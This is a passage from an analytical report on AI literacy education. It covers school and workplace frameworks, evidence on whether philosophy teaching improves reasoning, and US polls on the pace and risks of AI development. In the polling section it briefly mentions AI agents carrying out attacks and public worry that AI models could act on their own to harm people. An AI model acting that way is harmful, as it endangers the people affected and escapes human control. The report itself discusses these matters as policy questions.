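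In the competence closest to philosophy, pupils judge how far a particular use of AI fits "ethical principles and human values". At the advanced level, they apply "multiple ethical principles" to the same use, weigh the trade-offs and consider who gains and who could suffer. A good teacher could cover all of Ruth, Owen and Leila's disagreement about a slowdown as part of this competence. But the suggested activity uses AI that analyses climate data, and pupils weigh better predictions against a less transparent model. They can do this well without considering a conflict between moral principles.

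Some of the activities are more philosophical than their headings suggest. Pupils compare original work with AI-generated poems and discuss what makes something "original". Older pupils look at art made by a human, an AI system and both together, and consider who deserves credit as the artist. These are conceptual questions with no agreed answer, and the framework leaves them open.

The competences and activities do not cover whether people should build more powerful systems at all, nor do they deal with human extinction, loss of control over AI or the interests of future generations. Pupils learn that refusing to use AI can be a responsible choice, but only when working on their own essay or project. The closest they come to a collective decision is an activity in which they research the environmental effects of data centres and identify policies for responsible development.

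Eight-year-olds may not need lessons on whether AI could cause human extinction, but leaving the topic out is harder to justify at the advanced level, where pupils already discuss how recommendation systems might affect people's votes. One of the framework's aims is for learners to see AI systems as "deliberate and human-driven, rather than inevitable", which is a good starting point for discussing how fast AI development should go.

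### Philosophical answers taught as facts

The framework classes its positions on machine minds as knowledge. According to one knowledge statement, AI "lacks emotions, ethical reasoning, critical thinking, context and originality" and only simulates them. Pupils at the basic level should know that AI lacks "authentic context or understanding". Advanced pupils practise explaining how AI tools work without attributing human traits to them.

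There is a good practical reason to tell pupils that chatbots have no feelings. A child who believes that a chatbot loves her is easier to exploit, and a plain statement that it has no feelings may protect her better than a discussion of consciousness. One activity has pupils look for features that may keep them using a chatbot, such as streak counts, character names and excessive agreement.

Still, functionalists and biological naturalists disagree about what it would take for a machine to understand or feel anything, and the framework presents one answer and leaves out the dispute. The statement may well be right about the feelings of today's chatbots. Its claim about originality is shakier, because an OpenAI model solved a long-standing mathematical problem in September 2026. The works cited in support of the statement date from 2016 to 2023. A pupil who learns the statement as a fact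 about AI in general will be poorly prepared to ask whether a future system could have moral status.

A small addition to one basic activity could fix this. Pupils already decide whether phrases such as "AI thinks" and "AI understands" are misleading. The teacher could also ask what a machine would have to do, or be, for those phrases not to be misleading.

The knowledge statements also contain a normative premise, that people should understand, audit and regulate AI systems so that their use "maximises benefits and minimises harm for individuals and society". Most people would agree that AI needs some regulation, but maximising benefits and minimising harm is one view of what regulation is for. Leila rejects that view when it means adding up gains and losses across strangers. A philosophy teacher would want pupils to notice that the premise is a value judgement.

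The word "AI" is also less clear than the lessons assume. In a game called "AI or Not", younger pupils sort smart home devices and apps by whether they use AI. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) argues that the term has no single clear referent. People use it for mathematical methods, particular products, infrastructure such as data centres, and machines that don't exist yet, such as a superintelligence, and they often switch between these meanings without noticing.

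This conceptual analysis is useful and would make the game more interesting. The paper also draws stronger conclusions, including that policies to govern "AI" must fail if the word doesn't pick out a unified class of technologies. That seems too strong, because lawmakers can define a narrower target for each rule. Luccioni and LaCroix also treat much of the fear of AI as a moral panic that AI companies encourage because it makes their products look powerful. Companies may benefit from the fear, but they could do so whether or not the danger is real. A literacy course built on this paper and one built on Amodei's essays could both be described as critical, yet they would leave students with very different views of existential risk.

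### UNESCO's competency frameworks

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, published separate AI competency frameworks for students and teachers in 2024. The student framework has 12 competencies in four strands: a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, AI techniques and applications, and AI system design. Half of the competencies fall under mindset and ethics, compared with seven of 19 in the European framework.

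The titles in those two strands include "Human agency", "Human accountability" and "Citizenship in the era of AI". The last is the most promising place to discuss the pace of AI, because it treats the student as a member of a society that has to live with the technology. UNESCO's teacher framework has 15 competencies in five strands. Two are again mindset and ethics, and the others cover the foundations and applications of AI, teaching with it, and using it for professional learning.

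Counting competencies gives a limited picture of what programmes teach. A class could spend a year on "ethics" and learn only rules about plagiarism and privacy, while a lesson on self-driving cars could reach hard questions about responsibility.

### Staff training under Article 4

The main legal text for adults in Europe is Article 4 of the EU's AI Act. Since 2 February 2025 it has applied to providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) explains that the article originally required both to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others operating AI on their behalf.

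The EU softened this duty in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. According to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), stakeholders had reported that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation, and data indicated that it added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller firms. The preamble also suggests that the Commission and member states could draw on the European school framework when they support employers, so gaps in that framework may spread to adult training.

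The AI Act's definition of AI literacy covers more people than its training requirement. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow providers, deployers and "affected persons" to deploy AI in an informed way and to become aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. An affected person might be a job applicant whose application an AI system screens. But Article 4 requires organisations to train only the people who work with AI on their behalf, which includes the recruiter using the system but not the applicant.

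Germany's federal network regulator gives an idea of what the courses might contain. Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy* recommends combining technical, legal and ethical aspects, and outlines three stages:

1. Staff learn the basics of data and AI, including terms, history, the main technologies and general opportunities and risks.
2. They study their organisation's role, the technical side of the systems it uses, and the specific risks and legal classification of those systems.
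3. They take training for their own job, which may focus on technical, legal or ethical aspects.

The outline is not binding, and ethics appears by name only as one option in the last stage. This order is reasonable for workplace training, since an employer has good reason to teach staff not to paste customer data into a chatbot and much less reason to pay for a discussion of future generations. But it means that the EU's legal duty to promote AI literacy, set out in Article 4, leaves most of the public out. It would be unfair to call Article 4 a failure for this reason, because it was never meant to prepare citizens for a vote on superintelligence.

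### Literacy for the workforce

National policy in the United States has a similar emphasis. An executive order of April 2025 promotes AI education so that young people can "use and create the next generation of AI technology" and become "active and responsible participants in the workforce of the future". Tadimalla, Cary and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive AI Literacy*, quote the order and object that it treats literacy as a means to jobs and national competitiveness. They also describe heavy spending by companies with products to sell, including teacher training sponsored by Microsoft and OpenAI and a $4 billion pledge by Microsoft for AI education.

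Tadimalla and colleagues fear that skill in using AI is crowding out ethical reasoning about it. They would instead teach students to treat technology as "a choice to be made", to think more critically, and to have a sound grasp of epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. They worry about both "uninformed AI champions" and "uninformed AI opponents", which is more even-handed than most writing on the subject. But this is a position paper, and they argue that a gap exists without measuring its size.

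*AI Literacy Frameworks*, a comparison by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, gives the complaint some support. It sorts the contents of existing frameworks into nine domains and finds that most frameworks concentrate heavily on the four that cover practical competence. The other five, which include governance, human agency and societal awareness, get less attention. Existential risk and moral status have no domain of their own, so even a framework that covered all nine domains equally could leave them out.

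### What people who know more about AI think of it

The home page of the AILit Framework lists "anxiety and misconceptions" about AI's role in daily life as a single barrier to AI literacy. This comes close to the deficit model, in which people worry because they lack knowledge. If that model were right, people who know more about AI should be keener on it.

Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel (2025) found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* that people and countries with lower AI literacy were typically more receptive to AI. Their surveys confirmed that people expect the reverse. They compared 27 countries using opinion data and ran six further studies of individuals, including one of American undergraduates. They measured literacy mainly with test questions that have right and wrong answers, and receptivity by people's use of AI or interest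 in using it. In the undergraduate study, the students who understood AI least reported using it more for their assignments.

The proposed explanation is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. A chatbot that writes a poem or comforts someone appears to do what only humans can do, and this produces less awe in people who know about training data and statistical prediction. Consistent with this explanation, the pattern weakened or reversed for tasks that don't seem to require human qualities, such as analysing test results.

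The study also does not show that education makes people more worried about AI. It measured receptivity to using AI, and participants with lower literacy were readier to use it even though they tended to see it as less capable, less ethical and more frightening. A student can let a chatbot write her essay and still think that AI will end badly for humanity. So we can infer little from the finding about whether informed people would favour a slowdown.

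*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) summarises a survey on ChatGPT by Lee and colleagues, which found that people who knew more about the chatbot saw greater risks in it, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. In an older American survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe (2019), by contrast, people with experience in computer science or programming were much more likely than others to support the development of AI. These results can all be true because the studies measured different kinds of knowledge (a test score, familiarity with one product, a technical background) and different attitudes.

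To find out what people know about chatbot failures, Li and colleagues gave 960 American participants everyday scenarios involving an imaginary chatbot called Waso. In one, a user asks for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy. The 24 scenarios covered 12 ways such systems fail, and eight experts checked which failure each one illustrated. Participants were widely aware of failures that show up in the output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of problems that arise earlier, for example in how developers collect data.

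The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so they may be more comfortable with technology than the average American. The scenarios also don't cover catastrophic risk. But the result suggests that people can become competent users while learning very little about the companies' decisions, which are the subject of public deliberation on the pace of AI.

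### Why these correlations do not show what teaching would do

Suppose that 100 of 200 people are worried about AI and the other 100 are not. Worry makes people read, so 50 of the worried study the subject, compared with only 10 of the unworried, and the reading changes nobody's mind. A researcher who then surveys all 200 will find that 83% of the well-informed are worried (50 of 60), compared with 36% of the uninformed (50 of 140). The researcher could wrongly conclude that knowledge causes worry, when a course for the 140 uninformed people might not change anyone's mind.

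Cause and effect can run the other way in this example because people chose whether to learn. A third factor can also produce a correlation. Programmers know more about AI than most people do, but they also tend to earn more, and many work in an industry that gains from AI. Their support for it may come from their income or their colleagues. Comparisons between countries are even weaker evidence, since countries with more AI expertise also differ in wealth, population age and trust in government.

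A school system could test whether an AI course changes students' attitudes by assigning classes by lottery to take it this term or next, then comparing the two groups' attitudes before the second group starts. A clear difference would probably be due to the course.

Even then, the result would apply only to that course. AI literacy under the European framework would include both a term on getting better answers from a chatbot, which might make pupils more favourable towards AI, and a term on biased data and energy use, which might make them less favourable.

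## Whether teaching philosophy improves reasoning

Philosophy graduates score very well on American graduate and law school admissions tests, and philosophy departments advertise this. The scores may show that good reasoners are drawn to philosophy, rather than that philosophy taught them to reason. If philosophy did teach them, that would support the fifth premise of the argument for philosophical education, that education can give citizens an ability many of them lack.

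### Good reasoners choose philosophy

Prinzing and Vazquez (2024), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, tested 157 American students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course, before it could have taught them much. One test used questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as how many sheep a farmer has left if he has 15 and all but 8 die. Many people answer seven, but the correct answer is eight. The students gave more correct answers than any group of American adults in earlier studies, including adults with graduate degrees.

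This is a clear selection effect, though it did not appear on every measure. The students rated themselves about as open-minded as other people rated themselves, so if philosophy graduates are more open-minded than their peers, teaching could be part of the reason.

The review also covered research on college courses, most of it discouraging. Claudia María Álvarez Ortiz analysed 52 studies and did not find that philosophy courses improved critical thinking more than other courses did. Argument mapping, in which students draw the steps of an argument as a diagram, had better results. In one study, students who learned it improved much more on logic puzzles than students who had wanted to take the course but could not enrol. Because both groups wanted to take the course, this comparison addresses part of the selection problem. But in another study, argument mapping seemed to help weak students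 while strong ones got worse. Prinzing and Vazquez concluded that there was no evidence that studying philosophy had caused the differences between philosophers and other people.

### Following students from the first year to the last

A year later, Prinzing and Vazquez (2025) published *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, which used survey records from 649,511 students at 804 American colleges, including 4,843 philosophy majors. They could not randomly assign students to majors, but the students had answered questions at the start of their first year and again at the end of their last, which allowed a fairer comparison than the usual league tables.

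Researchers compared philosophy majors with students in other subjects who had the same scores when they started college. For the admissions tests, the baseline was the SAT, which American students take before college. SAT scores already reflect family income, good schooling and most other early advantages, so holding them constant removes much of the influence of those advantages, even if nobody measured them.

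The adjustment was necessary because students with higher verbal SAT scores were more likely to major in philosophy, with the odds rising 57% for each standard deviation. Students who rated themselves as more curious and open-minded in their first year were also more likely to choose it.

| Final-year measure | Philosophy compared with other majors, after adjustment | Effect size | Philosophy's rank |
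|---|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal (language, for graduate school) | 573 against 540 | 0.48 | 1st of 57 |
| LSAT (mainly logic, for law school) | 157 against 155 | 0.35 | 1st of 57 |
| GRE Quantitative (mathematics) | No significant difference | – | 30th of 57 |
| Habits of Mind (self-rated curiosity, rigour and similar traits) | Higher | 0.24 | 1st of 62 |
| Pluralistic Orientation (self-rated openness to other views) | Higher | 0.21 | 6th of 62 |

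An effect size here is the gap between two groups, measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.48 puts the average philosophy major ahead of about 68% of comparable students, and an effect of 0.24 puts them ahead of about 59%. These gains are useful but too small to turn a poor reasoner into a good one.

Philosophy students did not pull ahead in mathematics, which makes the other results more believable. If they had done well only because they were more ambitious or better at sitting exams, they would probably have done better in mathematics too.

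Few students take the GRE or LSAT, so Prinzing and Vazquez also checked whether only the best philosophy students had taken them. They found no sign that high SAT scores were a stronger predictor of taking the tests among philosophy majors than among other students. A second analysis that also accounted for income, parents' education, political views and other background factors gave similar results.

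One remaining weakness is that the students reported their own test scores. In the comments on Daily Nous' *How to Show that Studying Philosophy Improves Thinking Skills*, the philosopher Chris Surprenant says that students often lie about their academic performance. He adds that this would distort the comparison only if philosophy majors lied more than others, but nobody has shown that they do.

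The SAT is also an imperfect measure of students' ability when they arrive, so adjusting for it removes only part of the original difference. Suppose that 90% of the variation in SAT scores reflects real ability, and that philosophy students arrive with an advantage worth 50 points on the later test. The adjustment removes 45 points, and the other 5 look like an effect of philosophy. An error of that size could not explain a 33-point gap. Imperfect adjustment is a bigger worry for the LSAT because, as Prinzing and Vazquez acknowledge, the SAT has no section on logical reasoning. Students who chose philosophy may already have been better at logic in ways their SAT scores did not show.

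Even with a perfectly accurate starting score, we would not know how fast a student was going to improve. Someone who loves arguing may choose philosophy and also spend four years arguing with friends, and would have improved even if they had studied chemistry. The self-ratings are also harder to trust because philosophy teachers praise open-mindedness, and their students may learn to describe themselves that way.

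Vazquez and Prinzing (2025), in a shorter article with the same title, disclose that the American Philosophical Association funded the research. The association also publishes the journal in which the study appeared and has an obvious interest in the result. This is a reason to want an independent replication, but the adjustments are sensible, and Vazquez and Prinzing had published a much less flattering conclusion the year before.

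The two papers are consistent. According to the review, nobody had suitable data on the same students before and after a degree, and the later study used such data. Its results make it likely that a philosophy degree improves verbal reasoning somewhat, with weaker support for improvements in logic and intellectual habits. But a degree takes years, and hardly anyone proposes one for every citizen. An hour a week of philosophy at school is a more realistic proposal.

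### Two trials in English primary schools

Matthew Lipman, an American professor, developed Philosophy for Children in 1970. In the English version, a class looks at a story, picture or short film and then discusses a concept it raises, such as truth, fairness or bullying. The teacher encourages the children to ask questions, give reasons and respond to one another.

Early studies of the programme were promising but mostly small. Gorard, Siddiqui and See (2015), in *Philosophy for Children*, report that an earlier review found an average effect size of 0.43. They also point out that some studies used a reasoning test written for the programme, which probably favoured the children who had taken part in the programme.

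Their own trial was much larger, with 3,159 pupils in 48 schools, aged about 8 to 10 at the start. The evaluators randomly chose which schools would start the programme and which would carry on as usual. In the schools that started it, pupils had roughly one philosophy session a week for just under a year. The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds research on teaching, paid for the trial.

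Randomising schools rather than individual children made sense because a teacher cannot easily hold a philosophical discussion with half a class without the other half learning from it, and teachers in the same school share ideas. Random assignment also prevented keen head teachers from putting their schools into the philosophy group.

The disadvantage is that children in one school resemble one another. They have the same teachers and often come from similar homes, so 60 children in one school provide less information than 60 children in 60 schools. Suppose that a tenth of the variation in test scores comes from differences between schools. Statisticians then divide the number of pupils by

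1 + (m − 1) × 0.1,

where m is the number of pupils per school. Here m is about 66, so the divisor is about 7.5, and the trial is roughly as informative as one that randomised 420 children individually.

Gorard and colleagues reported effect sizes of 0.12 in reading and 0.10 in mathematics, equivalent to about two months of extra progress on the foundation's scale. They found no evidence of improvement in writing. Children eligible for free school meals, a common marker of poverty, seemed to gain more, at four months in reading and three in mathematics.

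The report did not include significance tests, which estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Camden reports in *EEF defends philosophy report* that Andrew Old, a mathematics teacher, thought it entirely possible that the results were due to chance. The foundation replied that evaluators use various statistical approaches and that it had rated the findings only moderately secure, at three out of five.

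Old had a point, because readers needed some calculation of how easily chance could produce such a result to know how seriously to take two months of progress. In a trial equivalent to 420 individually randomised children, chance alone would produce a gap of 0.12 or more in either direction about one time in five. The result would be more precise than this if the evaluators adjusted well for the pupils' earlier scores. The precision also depends on how much schools differ, and the figure of a tenth used here is only an assumption.

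The foundation wrote in *Philosophy for Children* that further evaluation was needed before anyone could be confident of the same results in other schools. It then funded a second trial. *Evaluation of philosophy for children* (Lord, Dirie and colleagues, 2021) compared 75 schools that received the programme with 123 that did not. The trial's entry in the public ISRCTN register, *Evaluation of the effectiveness of philosophy for children*, shows that the plan was again to randomise whole schools. Daily Nous' *Philosophy for Kids Is not Math for Kids or Reading for Kids* gives the number of pupils as 3,601.

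The study in 198 schools produced no evidence of an effect on reading or mathematics, either for all pupils or for those eligible for free school meals. The Education Endowment Foundation gives its highest security rating to the main result, on reading among the poorer pupils. The estimated effects shrank as the studies grew, from 0.43 in the early research to about 0.1 in 48 schools and nothing detectable in 198. This pattern is common when small studies are easier to publish if their results are exciting.

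After two years, 35 of the 75 schools were not teaching the programme at the expected level, and six of those had not taught it at all. An average over all 75 may therefore understate the programme's effect when schools teach it properly. Comparing only the schools that persisted with the 123 others would be a mistake, because the lottery did not determine which schools persisted, and those that did may have had steadier leadership or more enthusiastic teachers.

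For public deliberation, the results on social and communication skills matter more than those on mathematics. Lord and colleagues found no evidence of an effect on either, but they measured social and communication skills with just two items in a pupil survey, one about being good at explaining ideas and the other about working with people who disagree. A child could become much better at listening and still give the same answers as before, or even more modest ones.

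The teachers had a very different impression. In the schools with the programme, 96% thought pupils had become more respectful of others' opinions, and 93% thought pupils expressed their views more clearly. Teachers see far more than a two-item survey can record, but they knew their school was trying something new and had put effort into it, which may have influenced their answers. Researchers could settle the matter by recording discussions in both groups of schools and having strangers rate them without knowing which schools had the programme. The foundation has no plans for a further trial, because the programme did not raise attainment.

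The larger trial is good evidence against promoting philosophy as a way to improve test results. It provides much less evidence about whether philosophy helps children disagree well, which was closer to the programme's original purpose.

### Courses that change moral opinions

Skills often fail to transfer from one subject to another, so studying philosophy may mainly make people better at solving philosophical problems. This would disappoint anyone hoping that it makes people better readers, but it matters less when the public question is itself philosophical, such as how much weight future people deserve.

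Kerem Oktar and colleagues followed 137 students in an introductory ethics course and 62 psychology students through a semester. At the start and end, the students gave their views on 12 moral controversies, including abortion, immigration limits and eating meat. According to Prinzing and Vazquez's review, the ethics students changed their views more than the psychology students. They also reported relying less on intuition and emotion, relative to deliberation, when judging these questions.

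Prinzing and Vazquez reanalysed the data on general traits and found more mixed results. The ethics students had come to prefer deliberation more, but their general preference for intuition had also risen. Neither group had become more open-minded about evidence. The students had chosen their own courses, so the ethics students may have been more willing to change their minds from the start.

Students can report a change of opinion in a questionnaire without changing their behavior. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) therefore looked at what students bought. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to one of two topics. One group read an article on the ethics of eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes, while the other did the same with an article on giving to charity. Both groups could also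 watch a related video.

The researchers obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students from before and after the lesson. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that included meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. In the meat group, 43% of students agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity group.

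This is some of the best evidence that philosophy teaching can affect a decision outside the classroom, because the comparison group also had a philosophy lesson and the findings did not depend on the students' own accounts of their diets. It is less clear that the students had learned to reason. The reading on meat defended vegetarianism, and the students moved towards its conclusion. They may have weighed the argument and found it good, or they may have responded to the video or to what their classmates seemed to think. The researchers could not tell which part of the teaching had caused the change.

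An article in favour of slowing AI development, followed by an hour's discussion, might well change how some students vote. An article on the cures that a slowdown would delay might also change votes. Neither result would show that students had become better at judging the question.

### Professional philosophers and the order of questions

If philosophical training makes moral judgement more reliable, professional philosophers should have very reliable judgement. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested part of this prediction in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) by looking for order effects, which occur when people answer the same questions differently depending on which comes first.

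Some of their scenarios were versions of the trolley problem. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man into its path. People tend to judge diverting the trolley more harshly if they have considered pushing the man first. The order doesn't change either case, so it should not affect a firm moral judgement.

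The philosophers showed order effects about as large as those of other academics and of people outside universities. The order of the cases even influenced which general moral principles the philosophers later endorsed. Some of them may therefore have chosen a principle to fit the verdicts they had just given, rather than using the principle to reach those verdicts.

Haste does not seem to explain the bias in philosophers' judgments. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case. This did not reduce the bias. Philosophers who said they were experts on the issues in question did no better.

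These results are more striking because philosophers are probably unusually reflective even before their training. Despite both advantages, they were no steadier than other academics. Prinzing and Vazquez similarly report in their review that, among people with doctorates or professional degrees, philosophers scored no higher than others on logic, reflection or open-mindedness, although both groups scored close to the top of the scales.

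The studies weaken the idea that philosophically trained people's intuitions about strange cases deserve special trust. Someone asked about delayed cures and then about human extinction might answer differently if the questions came in the opposite order, and a philosophy degree may do little to prevent this. The studies do not show that philosophical training is useless, since a philosopher whose verdict depends on the order of the cases may still be much better than most people at finding a missing premise or explaining an opponent's view.

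### A trial on judgements about AI risk

None of these studies was designed to test whether philosophy teaching improves judgements about AI risk. A good trial would be expensive, but it could reuse most of the design of the English school trials.

Suppose each school volunteers one class of 16-year-olds, and a lottery divides the schools into three groups. The first group has ten lessons on the philosophical questions about AI, including burdens of proof, future people and consent. The second has ten technical lessons on how AI systems work and fail. The third carries on as usual and has the philosophy lessons the following year. The technical group is essential because the experiment tests the claim that technical education isn't enough.

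Researchers should not count a shift towards or away from a slowdown as success, since well-educated people can support either. Better tests would include the following:

- Students read an unfamiliar argument about AI and identify the value judgement it relies on. Markers do not know which lessons the students had.
- Students give their view on a slowdown and name a fact that would change it. Ruth, who counts only people alive now, could answer that the slowdown would have to cut the risk by more than 1.25 percentage points.
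- Students explain the best case for the view they reject, and people who hold that view judge the explanation.
- Half of each group reads about delayed cures before extinction, and the other half reads them in reverse order. If the philosophy lessons make judgement steadier, the order should matter less in that group.

At least one test should cover a technology the lessons never mentioned, to see whether the skill transfers. The researchers should also repeat the tests a year later. People who disagree about AI should approve the reading list beforehand, because the meat study shows how easily a lesson can move students toward the views in its reading.

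A trial needs around 400 individually randomised people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the gains in philosophy majors' self-rated habits. If the trial randomises schools instead, with one class of 25 from each and a tenth of the variation lying between schools, it needs about 1,360 people per group, or some 160 schools and 4,000 students in all. The second trial of Philosophy for Children had 198 schools.

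Adults would be harder to recruit. In the Daily Nous discussion, David Wallace suggests offering students perhaps $1,000 to sign up for a philosophy course, so that far more apply than there are places, and then assigning the places by lottery. The same method could work for an evening course open to the public. The researchers would have to test everyone who won a place, including those who dropped out, because the people who finish a philosophy course are also self-selected.

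## Opinion polls on the pace, risks and control of AI

Politicians look at polls of the general public, few of whom will ever take ten lessons on AI and the burden of proof. For several years, American polls have shown more worry than enthusiasm about AI.

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) includes a series of polls asking adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew asked 3,488 people this question in June 2026.

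| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The national figure rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026, but almost all of the rise happened between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when ChatGPT became famous and the Future of Life Institute published its open letter. The figure has hardly moved since. News reports often compare the 2021 and 2026 figures, which is accurate but suggests a steady climb. A change of wording does not explain the jump, because only the 2021 version of the question began with a short description of AI, and the answers in 2022, without it, were nearly the same (Pew Research Center, 2026).

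The flat average also conceals opposite trends in two age groups. Among adults under 30, the share who are more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%. Pew's report concentrates on the younger group, but the fall in the older group is almost as large and harder to explain.

### Margins of error and where respondents come from

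A poll of a few thousand people is an estimate of what more than 250 million American adults think. The margin of error describes how far the estimate could be off because of who happened to be drawn. For a simple random sample of n people, when about half of them give a certain answer, it is roughly

98 / √n percentage points.

If a pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 results would fall within this distance of the true figure.

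The formula gives a margin of 2.1 points for AP-NORC's September poll, in which 64% of 2,140 adults said AI was developing too fast. But Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, gives a margin of 2.9 points, mostly because of weighting. If young men make up 10% of the population but only 5% of the respondents, the pollster counts each of them twice, so the result depends more heavily on a few people. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) describes weights for a July poll based on a large government survey and the results of the 2024 presidential election. With a margin of 2.9 points, the September poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,140 adults.

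Smaller groups have larger margins of error. If 700 of the respondents were Republicans, the margin for Republicans alone would be about 5 points. The rise in Pew's figure from 50% in 2025 to 52% in 2026 could easily be due to chance, since both figures have a margin of error.

The formula assumes that chance decided who took part. In a probability sample, the pollster draws people from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as postal addresses, so each person has a known chance of being invited. Pew and AP-NORC recruit their panels this way. Many people they invite decline, and weighting only partly corrects for this. In an opt-in sample, people sign up to answer surveys, often for a small reward. Weighting can give such a sample the right share of pensioners, but pensioners who sign up for online surveys may be more at ease with AI than other pensioners.

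A large sample does not correct for differences between panel members and everyone else. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people through online panels in March, and the margin-of-error formula would give a margin of 1.2 points. If panel members differ from everyone else by 5 points, adding respondents reduces the random error but does not remove that difference.

Published margins of error can also be too small. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a margin of 2.2 points for 2,000 interviews, which is the figure for a simple random sample of that size. But the firm recruited respondents by text message and through a panel, and weighted the answers, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

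### Is AI developing too fast?

In 2026, several organisations polled people about the pace of AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives results from February, before the summer's attacks by AI agents and the industry's calls for a slowdown. AP-NORC interviewed people between 24 and 28 September, after both.

| Poll | Month (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
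|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Blue Rose Research | March | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% |
| AP-NORC | September | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

The 63% and 64% figures don't show whether opinion changed over the summer, because the two polls differ in how many respondents were undecided. In Pew's poll, 16% said they were not sure, while the three answers in AP-NORC's poll add up to 99%, which leaves almost no room for the undecided. If Pew's respondents had been forced to choose, some of the unsure would have said "too fast", and the February figure would have been higher. The two polls are therefore compatible with no change, or even a small decline, in the share who would answer "too fast". Measuring any change would require asking the same question in the same way on both dates.

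Other polls also found majorities. In May, 71% told YouGov that AI was advancing too fast. When YouGov asked a similar question around the end of the month, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said so (YouGov, 2026), which implies a somewhat lower total. According to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 6 in 10 registered voters thought that the *use* of AI was moving too quickly. That differs from thinking that companies are developing it too quickly, since a person could want hospitals to adopt today's systems slowly and have no view about training larger ones.

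Questions about optimism produce much less agreement. When Blue Rose asked people about "the future development" of AI, 44% were optimistic and 41% were pessimistic. Two months later, a YouGov poll for The Economist asked about AI's effects on society. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 25% were optimistic and 51% were pessimistic. The polls used different samples, but they also asked about different things. Someone who expects AI to become far more capable could be optimistic about its development and pessimistic about its effects on society.

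### Slowing down, pausing and banning

People who say AI is developing "too fast" could support quite different policies. In a September poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Together, these views are close to Amodei's position, although few respondents are likely to have read his essays.

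Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that in a Politico poll the same month, 48% favoured pausing the development of more advanced models and 31% favoured continuing. About a fifth chose neither. The plurality for a pause is well below the share who call the pace too fast in other polls.

The 63% in the Common Dreams headline counts everyone who thought there was a "certain" to "moderate" risk of AI wiping out human society. Politico described these people as saying that AI "could destroy humanity one day", but Common Dreams described them as afraid. Someone who chose "moderate" may have meant a 20% chance or a 1% chance, and may not worry about it. In Häggström's terms, the answers show that people think the risk is above zero, but not how much risk they would accept.

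The wording matters even more for superintelligence, which most respondents have had little reason to think about. Two surveys from September 2026 show the difficulty:

- Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters and defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% opposed companies building it, and that 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.
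- In another poll, 68% of voters supported a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause AI and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026).

Support for the ban was ten points higher than opposition to building superintelligence, which is surprising because a person can oppose building it and still dislike the idea of a federal ban. Bryson Gillette's question was about companies, so voters who would rather have the government build superintelligence should count among the opponents, which makes the gap even more surprising. The bill combines two measures, and someone who wanted only the pause could support the whole package. Differences between the samples may also account for some of the gap. Neither figure is a definitive measure of how many Americans want a ban.

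Neither headline names a sponsor. Bryson Gillette is a public affairs and strategic communications firm, and its 2025 survey appears on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the subject. This connection puts the firm closer to the dispute than Pew is, though it does not make the 58% wrong. Readers also have reason to find out who paid for the 2026 survey before relying on it.

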